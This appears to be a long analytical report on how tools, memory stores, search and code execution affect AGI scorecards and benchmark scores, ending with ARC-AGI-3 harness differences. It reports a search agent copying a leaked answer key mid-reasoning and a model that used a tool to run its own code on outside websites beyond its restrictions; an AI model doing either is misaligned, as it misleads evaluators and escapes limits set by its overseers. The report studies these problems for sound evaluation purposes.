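The framework lists arithmetic under reasoning but mathematical problem solving under a different faculty, so a test designer could reasonably ban calculators for arithmetic questions and give them to all test-takers for word problems.

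Giving people and models the same tools may not help them equally. Most of the adults in the proposed sample couldn't program, so a code interpreter would help a model that writes code well but not most of the people. The model's advantage would be real, since using tools is one of the abilities on the list, but it would show up in the score for memory, reasoning, or whatever else the task was supposed to measure.

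The rule also takes a lot of work to follow. Each time a company adds a tool that could affect a test, the testers would have to give the tool to a new sample of people or stop claiming that the conditions match, which makes this step tempting to skip. ARC Prize's PRO-LONG runs did not meet the rule, because Astra had a code interpreter and the human players had none.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues left open whether the people an AI is compared with should have tools. They thought the answer might depend on the task and gave the example of a self-driving car. When judging whether the car is safe enough, it makes little sense to compare it with a person driving without any modern safety aids, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has some.

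The 2023 reasoning can give a different answer from the 2026 rule because it starts from the tools people have in ordinary life, while the 2026 rule starts from the tools the AI has. If a model without a spreadsheet were tested on bookkeeping, the 2023 reasoning would probably let the human bookkeepers use spreadsheets, but the 2026 rule would not. The 2023 reasoning is better for predicting whether an AI could replace a bookkeeper, and the 2026 rule is better for comparing abilities.

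### What other definitions count as one system

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A bare model can't meet this definition because it can't act without other software. The people the AI has to outperform use the usual tools of their jobs, so the definition seems to assume tools on both sides. It doesn't limit the harness or the number of models in the system.

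Morris and colleagues liked that the charter's definition doesn't depend on how a system works. They objected that economic value may not capture all of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, and that the wording seems to require an AI to be deployed in the economy before it counts as AGI. They preferred to ask what a system could do if deployed.

The vagueness has had practical consequences. The blogger Simon Willison found that the definition had not changed since at least March 2019, and pointed out the problem with signing an agreement with Microsoft that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived. Both parties would need to know, among other things, whether a single product has to outperform humans or whether a company's products can do so together.

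The forecasting question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) is stricter on this point. It asks users of a prediction website to estimate when an AI will first pass a set of tests, and one requirement is that the system be "unified". The system must be integrated enough, for instance, to explain its reasoning on a question-and-answer task or to report its progress aloud while it assembles a model. A set of specialised programs "cobbled together" for the tests would not qualify.

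This requirement would rule out some systems that whole-system grading might credit, such as a product that passes each question to a different specialised program with nothing connecting them. It wouldn't necessarily rule out a language model with a calculator, since the model can explain why it used the calculator and what the answer means. The Metaculus question therefore provides a way to check from the outside whether the components work as one system, which the term "built-in" does not.

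### Outside tests for the framework

Along with the framework, Google DeepMind launched a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to get other researchers to write the missing tests. Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties for which they thought good tests were scarcest. Entrants could try their tests on a selection of leading models. The announcement gave no rule about tools.

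The omission matters most for executive functions, because the framework includes working memory among them and defines it as the ability to manipulate information "internally". A system that reorders a list by running code is not doing so internally in the ordinary sense, so a test that followed the definition would turn off the code interpreter. But "internally" describes a mechanism, and the framework is supposed to be neutral about mechanisms, so entrants had to choose between following the definition and staying neutral. The contest left out the faculty of memory, even though the paper's own example of a tool spoiling a test involves memory.

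## Does an external memory store count as long-term memory?

A model with frozen weights will score zero for long-term memory storage when its external tools are off. The same model can pass some of the tests if the tester leaves a memory store on, but people disagree about whether it has then remembered anything.

### What the storage tests ask

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten points for storage among three kinds of memory. The test questions always come in a new session, after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience.

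Associative memory, worth 4%, means linking previously unrelated things. The tester might describe several invented people, each with a hobby and a job, and later ask the system who the botanist is. Other versions pair names with faces, voices or cartoon aliens. One point is for following a user's preferences without a reminder, such as always using the Oxford comma. Another is for remembering procedures. For example, the tester teaches the system a made-up cipher with a name, and two days later asks it to encrypt a message, giving only the cipher's name.

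Meaningful memory, worth 3%, means remembering the gist. The system reads a new 3,000-word story or watches a film, and later answers questions about the plot and the characters' motives. It must also recall the order of events, such as whether the user mentioned one topic before or after another.

Verbatim memory, also worth 3%, requires exact recall of a phone number, a limerick or a three-step proof. For a list of 10 to 20 words, the system must recall at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be right. In another test, it must redraw a circuit diagram.

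GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 0% on all three kinds. But the researchers ran GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which already had a memory feature. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company introduced saved memories in April 2024 and a year later let ChatGPT draw on past chats. Saved memories were meant for details such as a user's preference for the Oxford comma. The 0% score therefore applies to GPT-5 without a feature that ChatGPT users already had.

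### Five ways to carry information forward

The simplest substitute is a long context, where a harness could paste the full old transcripts into each new session. Whether they fit depends on how much text counts as 48 hours' worth of experience, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave open. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 290,000 words in two days and a million in a week. At roughly four tokens for every three words, a million-token window would hold the two days but not the week. Video would fill the window much sooner.

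Retrieval-augmented generation avoids the size limit by saving the transcripts and retrieving only a few passages. The software usually converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. This works well for the question about the botanist, because the question resembles the passage that answers it. It works badly for preferences, because a request to write an email looks nothing like an instruction about commas, so the search may never retrieve the instruction.

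Models can also write their own notes. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can ask a program to create, read, edit or delete files in a folder that persists between sessions. Anthropic adds a standing instruction to check the folder first and to assume that the context window may be reset at any moment. Notes work well for preferences and named procedures, since the model reads them whether or not they resemble the user's request. But the model has to guess which details will matter later, and it can't recover details it didn't write down, such as the text of a limerick.

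Memory features in consumer assistants combine these methods. ChatGPT's saved memories were at first short notes that the model wrote during a chat, usually when the user asked it to remember something. OpenAI found that these notes went stale. Its newer method, "dreaming", reviews past chats in the background and rewrites what ChatGPT keeps about the user, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. On OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Verbatim recall is a weak point. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats and advises users to save anything it should always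 remember.

The remaining method is to change the weights, either in the model itself or in a small adapter added to it. What the system has learned then affects every answer without a search or notes to read. It is difficult to add precise facts this way without damaging existing knowledge.

Judging from how each mechanism works, they suit different storage tests:

| Mechanism | What carries over | Tests it suits | Likely failures |
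|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The full record | Any text test, while the record fits | Long histories, films |
| Retrieval | Passages that resemble the question | Invented people, phone numbers, limericks | Unprompted preferences, changed facts, order of events |
| The model's own notes | Whatever the model wrote down | Preferences, named procedures | Details it didn't note |
| Consumer memory features | A summary of the user, plus saved facts | Preferences, changed facts | Exact wording |
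| Weight updates | Altered weights or an adapter | General associations | Exact details, older facts |

### The same model with and without a store

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured how much a memory store changes what an agent does. Their benchmark, MERIT, consists of short tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one session, for example, a simulated customer agrees on a partial refund with the agent and tells it not to pay yet. In a later session the agent has to pay the agreed amount, which appears neither in the new instructions nor in any record the agent can look up. A program checks whether the correct payment went through.

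Without a store, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini completed none of the jobs that depended on an earlier session, although it completed 83% to 100% of the others. With a store, it completed 55% to 100% of the dependent jobs that needed only one remembered fact. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are more capable models, also scored zero without a store on the customer-support jobs that the researchers gave them. These zeros follow from the design, because the researchers made sure there was no other way to find the fact. The scores with a store are more informative because they vary so much.

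Other experiments compare a memory store with the full history. LongMemEval, a common benchmark, asks questions about chat histories of around 115,000 tokens. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65.6% on it with the best memory system and 66.6% with the whole history in its context window. These histories fit easily into current context windows, so the benchmark can't measure how much a store helps when a history is too long to fit.

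Scores on the same benchmark, LongMemEval, can be far higher. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports between 92.2% and 95.6% for its own store with eight different models. The researchers conclude that the store, not the model, accounts for the quality. This is only partly convincing, because scores bunch together near the top of any test. Still, if a scorecard used LongMemEval to grade memory, all eight models would receive nearly the same mark for a component that none of them contained.

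A memory tool can easily get credit for gains that come from something else. In Anthropic's internal test of long searches, combining the memory tool with context editing, which clears old tool results out of the context window, improved performance by 39% over the baseline. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so it accounted for most of the gain.

### How stores fail

An external memory store can fail because the search misses the right passage. Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, found that their retriever, a simple similarity search, missed the evidence for 36% of questions. The model then has to answer without that evidence, however well it reasons.

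Outdated facts cause a different kind of failure. In MERIT's hardest jobs, the customer changes the agreed amount in a later session and the agent has to use the new one. Agents using retrieval succeeded on 30% to 95% of these jobs, depending on the model and the type of work. They failed because retrieval returned both amounts with nothing to show which was current. Success rates were higher with stores that overwrite old facts (70% to 100%) and with summaries that a language model rewrote after each session (80% to 100%). Adding retrieval to a fact store made it worse, since the search brought back old values that the store had replaced. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark in which a system must combine information from several conversations while avoiding facts that a later one has made invalid.

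How much detail a summary loses depends on how it is written. Mishra and Mishra first made summaries by cutting the text short, and on the tasks with changed facts this scored 0%, 15% and 0% in the three lines of work. When a language model wrote the summaries, the scores were 100%, 70% and 100%. Both methods count as "summary memory", so a scorecard that allowed a memory store without specifying which kind could give the same model very different scores.

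Even a perfect memory store doesn't guarantee that an agent will act correctly. In the jobs where facts had changed, retrieval gave the agent the latest value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times.

Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the refund jobs on which the other models scored 100%, even when given complete transcripts of the earlier sessions. In the rest, it quoted the right amounts but declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for those amounts was its own confirmation of what the customer had said. That is sensible for an agent handling other people's money, but a test that scores only the final payment would record it as poor memory.

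### Can the weights learn instead?

*Continual learning* means acquiring new knowledge or skills over time without losing the old ones, and current methods do it badly. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a language model that learned facts in batches, with its weights updated after each batch. After five further updates, it retained only 19.3% of the first batch. Mixing old material into each new batch raised retention to 84.8%, but the model recalled 31.0% of all 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% for a model that trained on everything at once. The updates also lowered scores on three general tests by 3 to 5 points and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by 13.7 points. A system that recalls 31% of what it has learned would do poorly on a scorecard that requires recalling 90% of a word list.

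Suri and Manocha avoid repeated training by training a second network once, in advance, to read a user's past sessions and produce an adapter for the language model in a single step. The adapter stays the same size regardless of the number of sessions. Their complete system, CLAM, combines the adapter with retrieval. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 40.6% with retrieval alone, 22.0% with the adapter alone, and 51.6% with both.

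The adapter was weakest on questions that depend on exact detail, scoring 5.9% on questions about time, compared with 22.7% for retrieval. It scored slightly higher than retrieval on questions that also draw on general knowledge, 35.4% to 32.3%. It helped most when the search had missed the evidence, but it added 4 to 5 points even when the researchers gave the model the right passages. The models were small, and the gains were less clear on LongMemEval, where the adapter added only 1.7 points to retrieval with Qwen3-4B, well within the margin of error. Another text-based memory system scored higher than CLAM on that benchmark.

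A November 2026 experiment by Jiajun Fan's team, described in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026), has attracted more attention. A model with 27 billion weights examined its own failures on mathematics problems, found an internal signal that separated the answers it had finished from those that ran out of room, and weakened that signal in its weights. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to cite the team's paper as a major turning point. The gain in skill is striking, but the model corrected a habit and did not store an experience, so it would still need some other method to recall a phone number from the day before.

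*Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists lifelong memory that scales without full retraining among the central open problems in designing large models. Even if researchers solve this problem, there are reasons to keep memories outside the weights. An operator can find and delete a line in a database, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an experience is much harder to delete, set an expiry date for, or trace back to its source once training has spread it across millions of weights. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for deploying language models safely, therefore recommends putting new information into an outside store first, watching how the system uses it, and moving only what proves stable into the weights. A company that followed this advice to protect its users' privacy would get no storage points for most of what its system remembers.

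### What would a store add to GPT-5's total?

GPT-5 scored zero on both storage (10 points) and avoiding hallucinations (4 points). By this report's own calculation, if a tester let it use search and a memory store and it then earned full marks in both areas, its total would rise from 57% to 71%. The tools could add no more in these areas, and GPT-5 would still be 29 points short of a full score.

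| Where the other 29 points are | Points |
|---|---|
| Speed | 7 |
| Visual processing | 6 |
| Working memory | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 4 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 |
| Fluency in recalling knowledge | 2 |
| General knowledge | 1 |

Memory and search therefore account for about a third of the gap between GPT-5's score and 100%. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, similarly expects a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better in an agent harness, especially on memory. But memory and search don't account for the other two-thirds of GPT-5's gap, so the claim that only the tool ban keeps it from qualifying as an AGI needs more support.

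Full marks for storage are also a generous assumption. A text-only store could plausibly earn six of the ten points, for preferences, procedures, stories, the order of events, exact wording and word lists. The other four involve faces, voices, films and diagrams, so the store would have to keep images and sound, and the model would have to interpret them. With six points for storage and four for hallucinations, the total would be 67%.

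The choice of formula matters more than either adjustment. If a tester multiplied the ten scores together and took the tenth root, instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get 0% with the tools off and about 65% if the tools earned full marks. Under that formula, the overall score would depend almost entirely on whether a database counts as memory.

### Location, integration or performance

Hendrycks and colleagues may accept an adapter as memory but not a database because the adapter's weights are inside the model and a database is outside. CLAM makes this distinction hard to maintain, because the language model's own weights never change. The software saves a small file of extra weights for each user and loads it when needed, and a tester could remove that file as easily as a database. *In-Cell Learning* likewise describes small updates that a developer can subtract to restore the exact released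 model. If anything detachable is external, then the adapter that Hendrycks and colleagues give as their example of real memory is external too.

Judging memory by its location would also produce odd scores. A tester who applied this rule to CLAM would presumably switch off retrieval and keep the adapter. The system would then score 22.0% on LoCoMo with Qwen3-4B, while retrieval scores nearly twice that.

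Integration is a better candidate criterion. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare two people who have learned a lesson. One has written it in a diary, which helps only if that person thinks to consult it. The other has absorbed the lesson and has it available everywhere. A model's output depends on its weights, θ, and on the text in its context window, C. Xu, Dai and Zhang say that calling a growing memory store learning is "treating a memo as a mind", because the store changes C but leaves θ unchanged. Without the store, an agent with thousands of saved experiences is no more competent than a new one.

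One argument for this is a theorem about new combinations of familiar ideas. Suppose a field has 100 basic concepts and each problem combines two of them, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. A system with an external store answers correctly when the store contains the pair. For other pairs, the frozen model has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves. If it gets a share *a* of those right and the target accuracy is *t*, the store needs at least (*t* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) of all the pairs. For a target of 90% and a model that gets 60% of unfamiliar pairs right, that is three-quarters, or about 3,700 examples. A model that learns the underlying rule through training may need far fewer, because the number depends on how complicated the rule is.

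The argument depends heavily on *a*. If the model can infer the rule from a few examples in its context window, *a* reaches the target and the store needs no particular number of pairs. Xu and colleagues accept this and acknowledge that nobody has run the comparison on leading models with equal computing power. The evidence they review is mixed. Yao and colleagues found that agents did better when they kept their reflections in weights than in an outside store, especially on unfamiliar types of question, but in other work retrieval was the better way to add facts. A note can also hold a rule instead of examples. A model that writes "the cipher shifts each letter by its position in the word" can use that note to encrypt messages it has never seen.

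The diary comparison also understates how integrated notes can be. A harness can put a summary of the user into every conversation, as ChatGPT's does, so the model doesn't have to look it up. *Cortex* (2026), which proposes a way to move context into weights, acknowledges that storing something internally doesn't ensure that the model will recall it or combine it with its other knowledge. Whether knowledge is in notes or weights, the practical question is how reliably the system uses it.

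The last criterion is performance, which is how Burnell and colleagues would judge memory. It is the easiest of the three to test, and it applies the same standard to an adapter and a folder of notes. But the storage tests mostly require recall, and a tape recorder with a good index could do much of that. Anyone who credits every system that passes would have to accept that some very simple machines have a memory like a person's.

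Harder tests would reduce the problem. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) moves in this direction by testing whether a store built from a web agent's past work contains what an experienced colleague would know. It passes whatever the store returns, up to a fixed length, to the same model each time, so that differences in score come from the store. A storage test could go further by changing the task while the store stays attached. After teaching the cipher, the tester could ask for a message in a different alphabet, or give the system a garbled message and ask what went wrong. A person who had learned the cipher could usually do both. If a system could do so only when someone had saved a similar case, its store should earn the points for verbatim recall but not the point for procedures.

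## How much do search and code execution change scores?

A memory store can raise a score from zero to near-perfect, because the tests it helps with are impossible without one. A model can attempt most other questions without search or code. Testers measure how much those tools add by running the same model on the same test with and without them.

Many of the newest score pairs come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. The figures for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on that model's results. DeepSeek's come from *HLE With Tools*, a page on LLM Reference, a website that collects published scores. The rest come from *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

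| Test | Model | Reported | Without tools | With tools | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Grok 4 | 2025 | 25.4% | 38.6% | +13.2 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% | +7.9 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Aug 2026 | 42.7% | 60.0% | +17.3 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | Sep 2026 | 56.6% | 63.6% | +7.0 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | Sep 2026 | 57.8% | 63.8% | +6.0 |
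| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 60.9% | 65.0% | +4.1 |
| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 91.3% | 93.9% | +2.6 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | Claude Opus 5 | Sep 2026 | 29.6% | 83.0% | +53.4 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 42.6% | 86.2% | +43.6 |
| BenchCAD (reconstructing machine parts) | Claude Fable 5 | Sep 2026 | 37.6% | 67.5% | +29.9 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | Sep 2026 | 36.6% | 82.1% | +45.5 |
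| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 43.7% | 84.3% | +40.6 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | Claude Fable 5 | Sep 2026 | 82.7% | 87.1% | +4.4 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 85.4% | 85.1% | −0.3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | Tongyi DeepResearch | Jun 2026 | 89.0% | 91.3% | +2.3 |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | Tongyi DeepResearch | Jun 2026 | 72.5% | 87.3% | +14.9 |

The MedMCQA gap comes from unrounded scores, so it is a tenth of a point larger than the rounded columns give.

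### Expert questions

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, meant to be hard for specialists and not answerable with a quick web search. When Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search the web, open pages and run code, its score rose by 4.1 points, or about 100 more correct answers.

A model can use search and code execution to find a fact it didn't know, do a long calculation, or check an answer it already suspected. Anthropic switched all the tools on together, so the results don't show how much of the 4.1-point difference came from each use. The score without tools measures what the model knows and can work out unaided, while the score with tools measures whether the system reaches the answer with or without their help.

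If a company publishes a score only with tools or only without them, readers can't tell how much the tools changed the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 57.2% with tools but gives no score without them. Fable 5.1 scored higher than that without tools, although the two companies' test conditions differ.

### What code does to a mathematics question

Suppose a test asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 are divisible by 7 or by 11, but not by both.

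Someone working by hand divides 10,000 by 7 and finds 1,428 multiples of 7. Dividing by 11 gives 909 multiples of 11. The 129 multiples of 77 are divisible by both, so they appear in both counts and the solver has to subtract them twice: 1,428 + 909 − 258 = 2,079. A mistake in any step gives a wrong answer.

With a code interpreter, the solver writes one line that checks all 10,000 numbers and counts those that meet the condition. The solver doesn't have to do the divisions or know to subtract the overlap twice, but still has to turn the question's wording into an exact condition. A solver who overlooks "but not by both" will get 2,208, even with perfect arithmetic. Code therefore changes what the question tests, from calculation and a little counting theory to careful reading and set-up.

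Code helps much less when calculation isn't the hard part. ArXivMath problems come from the abstracts of new research papers, and each has a definite final answer. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 four times on each of 49 problems, and tools added only 5 correct answers in 196 attempts. The model already solved nine in ten without tools, so it had little room to improve. Some of the problems may also have been in its training data, which runs to June 2026, the month the papers appeared.

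### Charts, machine parts and documents

The gap between scores with and without tools is largest on tests that depend on visual perception. Surge AI's Chartography has 100 tasks on specialised charts such as contour maps and wind roses. Graders accept any answer within a range that experts set for that type of chart. Without tools, a model has to judge the value from the picture. With tools, it can crop and enlarge the image, locate the marks on the axes and use code to calculate the value from their positions. Fable 5.1's score doubled with tools. The score without tools measures visual perception, and the score with tools also reflects how well the model can write programs to measure the image.

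Letting the model think for longer is a weaker substitute for tools. Anthropic found that using code on the image can be much cheaper than extra reasoning alone. In Google DeepMind's test of simple everyday questions, Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the remaining errors were in visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text.

On BenchCAD, tools mainly let the model check its work. The model sees pictures of an industrial part from several angles and has to write a program that builds the part in 3D. The score is the volume shared by the model's part and the real part, divided by the total volume they cover together. If two parts of equal size overlap by 60%, the score is 60 ÷ 140, or 43%. Fable 5.1 got about that without tools, when it had to write the whole program without seeing the result. With tools, a model can build the part, compare it with the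 pictures and correct the program, as a human designer normally would.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether systems may use tools on visual processing tasks. If tools affected scores on those tasks as they do on Chartography, a system's score could depend heavily on whether the tester allowed tools.

Tools add little when the model already has everything it needs. GDP.pdf, also from Surge AI, tests models on professional questions about documents such as dosage tables and quarterly accounts. The tools were again a computer and a way to crop images. Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of the graders' criteria without them and 85.1% with them. This small difference may be due to chance, and it gives no sign that the tools helped. The older Fable 5 gained 4.4 points with tools, which moved it from behind Fable 5.1 to ahead of it.

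### Factual questions

On factual questions, a model with search can look up answers instead of recalling them. Anthropic tests recall with AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics and lets the model decline to answer. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and Mythos 5.1 got 0.57. It declined less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic gives no score with search, and such a score would mostly measure how well the model finds pages.

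Wang and colleagues ran factual questions with and without search. Most of their experiments used Tongyi DeepResearch, a model that Alibaba trained to search the web and combine what it finds, on six sets of medical questions. Search added 14.9 points on MedMCQA but only 3.0 on Medbullets, although the model's scores without search were almost the same, at 72.5% and 73.2%.

Tongyi DeepResearch was trained to rely on search, but with search off it still beat the general model it was built from on all six sets.

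### When search finds the test itself

MedMCQA scores may have risen so much partly because the answers are online. People have copied medical exam questions onto revision sites, forums and data repositories for years. Wang and colleagues use the term *search-time contamination* for cases where a model searching for medical knowledge finds the test questions themselves. In one case, the model was partway through its reasoning when it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the question and its answer. It then abandoned its reasoning and gave the answer on the page.

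The researchers distinguished three kinds of leak. A search may return a site that hosts the test, a page may contain the question without the answer, or a page may contain both. They found the last kind by having another language model read the pages. Compared with human judgments on Medbullets, the model raised no false alarms but missed about one leak in six, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

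Search reliably helped only when it found a page with the answer. On MedMCQA, the share of provisional answers that were correct rose from 19% just before the model found such a page to 79% one step later. Results were often worse when the model found a page with only the question, perhaps because it searches longer when a question is hard. Even a leaked answer could mislead the model for a step or two if the website listed the options in a different order.

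The model opened a page with the answer for 507 of the 2,089 MedMCQA questions, about a quarter. Excluding those questions lowers its score with search from 87% to about 85%, still far above the 72% it got without search. This correction is rough, because the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the excluded ones. But it suggests that most of the gain came from finding medical information and a smaller part from finding the test itself.

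According to the study's summary, leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure is based on 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It appears to be the difference between the model's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions where the search returned no suspicious sites, 20.8%. This comparison assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. The model found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, and its score without those questions would be 23.3%. By either estimate, leaks explain less than half of the 9.4 points that search added.

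Search may raise scores only slightly even when it often turns up leaked answers. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, because it could already recall or work out most of the answers. Leaks may also have raised the 97% score, since the model's training data could have included the same websites.

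*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compares this older kind of contamination to two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Keeping the test private blocks only one way a score can rise for the wrong reason, and turning search off prevents only leaks during the test.

Test designers can limit the problem without giving up search. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions, had a model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if it came from such a source. The model being tested could open only pages whose addresses had already come up, because in earlier tests a model with a less restricted tool had found a way to run its own code on outside websites. The review seems to catch most of the remaining cases. When Anthropic (2026) improved the review and rechecked an older model, Claude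 Opus 4.6, it found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which the tester runs the agent once normally, once with the correct answer supplied, and once with a similar but wrong answer. If the agent's result matches whichever answer the tester supplied, the agent is copying.

Some tasks test the ability to look things up, a point *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes about agents that work on the live web. An assistant can't work out today's train times by reasoning, so a test that blocked search would measure nothing useful. Dating the tasks and answers lets testers know whether both are still current. In tests inside a company, answers may leak from its own files if the index the agent searches contains them.

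### Why ARC Prize keeps tools off

ARC Prize worries that a model's search queries could leak unpublished puzzles to the web, where later models might train on them.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* treats even normal testing as a leakage risk, because each puzzle has to pass through the servers of the company that made the model. ARC Prize asks those companies not to keep the data, releases a new version of the test about once a year, and monitors the gap between scores on its public and unpublished puzzles for signs of leakage.

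ARC Prize bans code for a different reason. It compares models with people and wants no test-taker, human or AI, to have extra information or strategies. People who solve the older puzzles get buttons that help them draw the answer but not find it. The policy therefore makes tools "opt-in, not opt-out" and requires testers to declare any tool they turn on. Declaring tools matters as much as banning them, since a reader who knows that a model had a code interpreter can take that into account.

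The rule covers ARC Prize's own tests of companies' models. Outside entrants who want ARC Prize to verify their systems may use the internet and other companies' models, as long as the service is publicly available and the whole run costs no more than $10,000. They must also publish their code, and their score on the unpublished puzzles must be close to their score on the public ones.

### Calculators and open books in exams for people

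Examiners had to decide whether to allow tools long before AI, and they often test both ways. In England, the GCSE in mathematics, taken at about 16, has one paper without a calculator and two with one. The American Advanced Placement exam in calculus also has parts with and without a calculator. This suggests that examiners think the two conditions measure different things, though we can't tell from it how much a calculator changes a student's mark.

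Examiners also change the questions when they allow calculators. They can use awkward numbers and real data because the arithmetic no longer takes up the time, and they wouldn't ask for a multiplication on its own. AI testers usually keep the questions the same, which is the right way to measure what a tool adds, but the run with tools may then include questions that no examiner would set for someone who had those tools.

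Students need to remember less for an open-book exam, but they still need some knowledge because they would run out of time if they looked everything up. Time limits do less to make knowledge necessary in AI tests. Anthropic allowed up to a million tokens for a question in Humanity's Last Exam, enough to read many web pages.

The American Fundamentals of Engineering exam gives every candidate the same searchable handbook on screen and no other references. Candidates don't have to memorise formulas, but they do have to know which one applies. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, a closed collection of sources that every system searches, so that scores differ only because of the model. Someone still has to check what is in the collection. One agent in their study, Valyu, draws on curated sources such as medical journals. It found no answers to the MedQA questions, but found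 them for 78% of the questions in a test written from those journals.

### Do better models gain less?

On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 13.2 points to Grok 4's score in 2025 and 4.1 to Fable 5.1's in September 2026. But DeepSeek's model gained 17.3 points from tools a month before Fable 5.1, so the gain depends more on how much a model can do without them than on the date.

Part of the decline is automatic, because a model that answers more questions correctly without tools has fewer left to gain. Dividing the gain from tools by the share of questions the model missed without them adjusts for this. Grok 4 missed 74.6% without tools and gained 13.2 points with them, equivalent to 18% of its misses. The figure is 30% for DeepSeek's model, 16% for Opus 5 and 10% for Fable 5.1, so tools also correct a smaller share of the misses for the best models. Test conditions may explain some of the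 difference. Mythos Preview, which gained 7.9 points, could use three million tokens with compaction, while Fable 5.1 had one million tokens and no compaction.

On charts, by contrast, tools raised Opus 5's score by 53 points and Fable 5.1's by 44, in both cases 76% of the points the model had missed without them. Fable 5.1 gained less because it reads charts better unaided and so had fewer points left to gain.

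On BenchCAD, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 both with and without tools, but the improvement was larger with tools. Opus 5 scored 36.6% without tools, a point below Fable 5, and 82.1% with them, nearly 15 points above Fable 5. Opus 5 and Fable 5 were about equally good at writing the program without tools, but Opus 5 was far better at using tools to correct it.

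## How did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

The two harnesses differed in how much of its earlier thinking and play Astra still had available when it chose its next move. Astra played the same games with the same permitted moves both times. ARC Prize gave it no search engine or code interpreter in either run, so such tools can't explain the difference in scores.

### Games without instructions

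The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026 with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper describing a set of turn-based games. At each step the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The player isn't told what the shapes are, what the actions do or what counts as winning. The games avoid language and rely only on "core knowledge", the basic ideas about objects and space that people acquire in early childhood. Anyone can play 25 of the games online, but ARC Prize uses a separate, unpublished set for its official scores.

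The ARC-AGI-3 score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means that the AI finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. ARC Prize chose this measure because it shows how much experience of a game the player needed, whereas most benchmarks that track efficiency measure only computing costs.

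ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If eight people try a level, three give up, and the other five finish in 18, 22, 30, 41 and 70 actions, the baseline is 30, because the three who gave up are not counted.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. Both can be true because some people may fail games that others solve, and about half of those who finish a level use more actions than the median, which lowers their score. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical person achieves.

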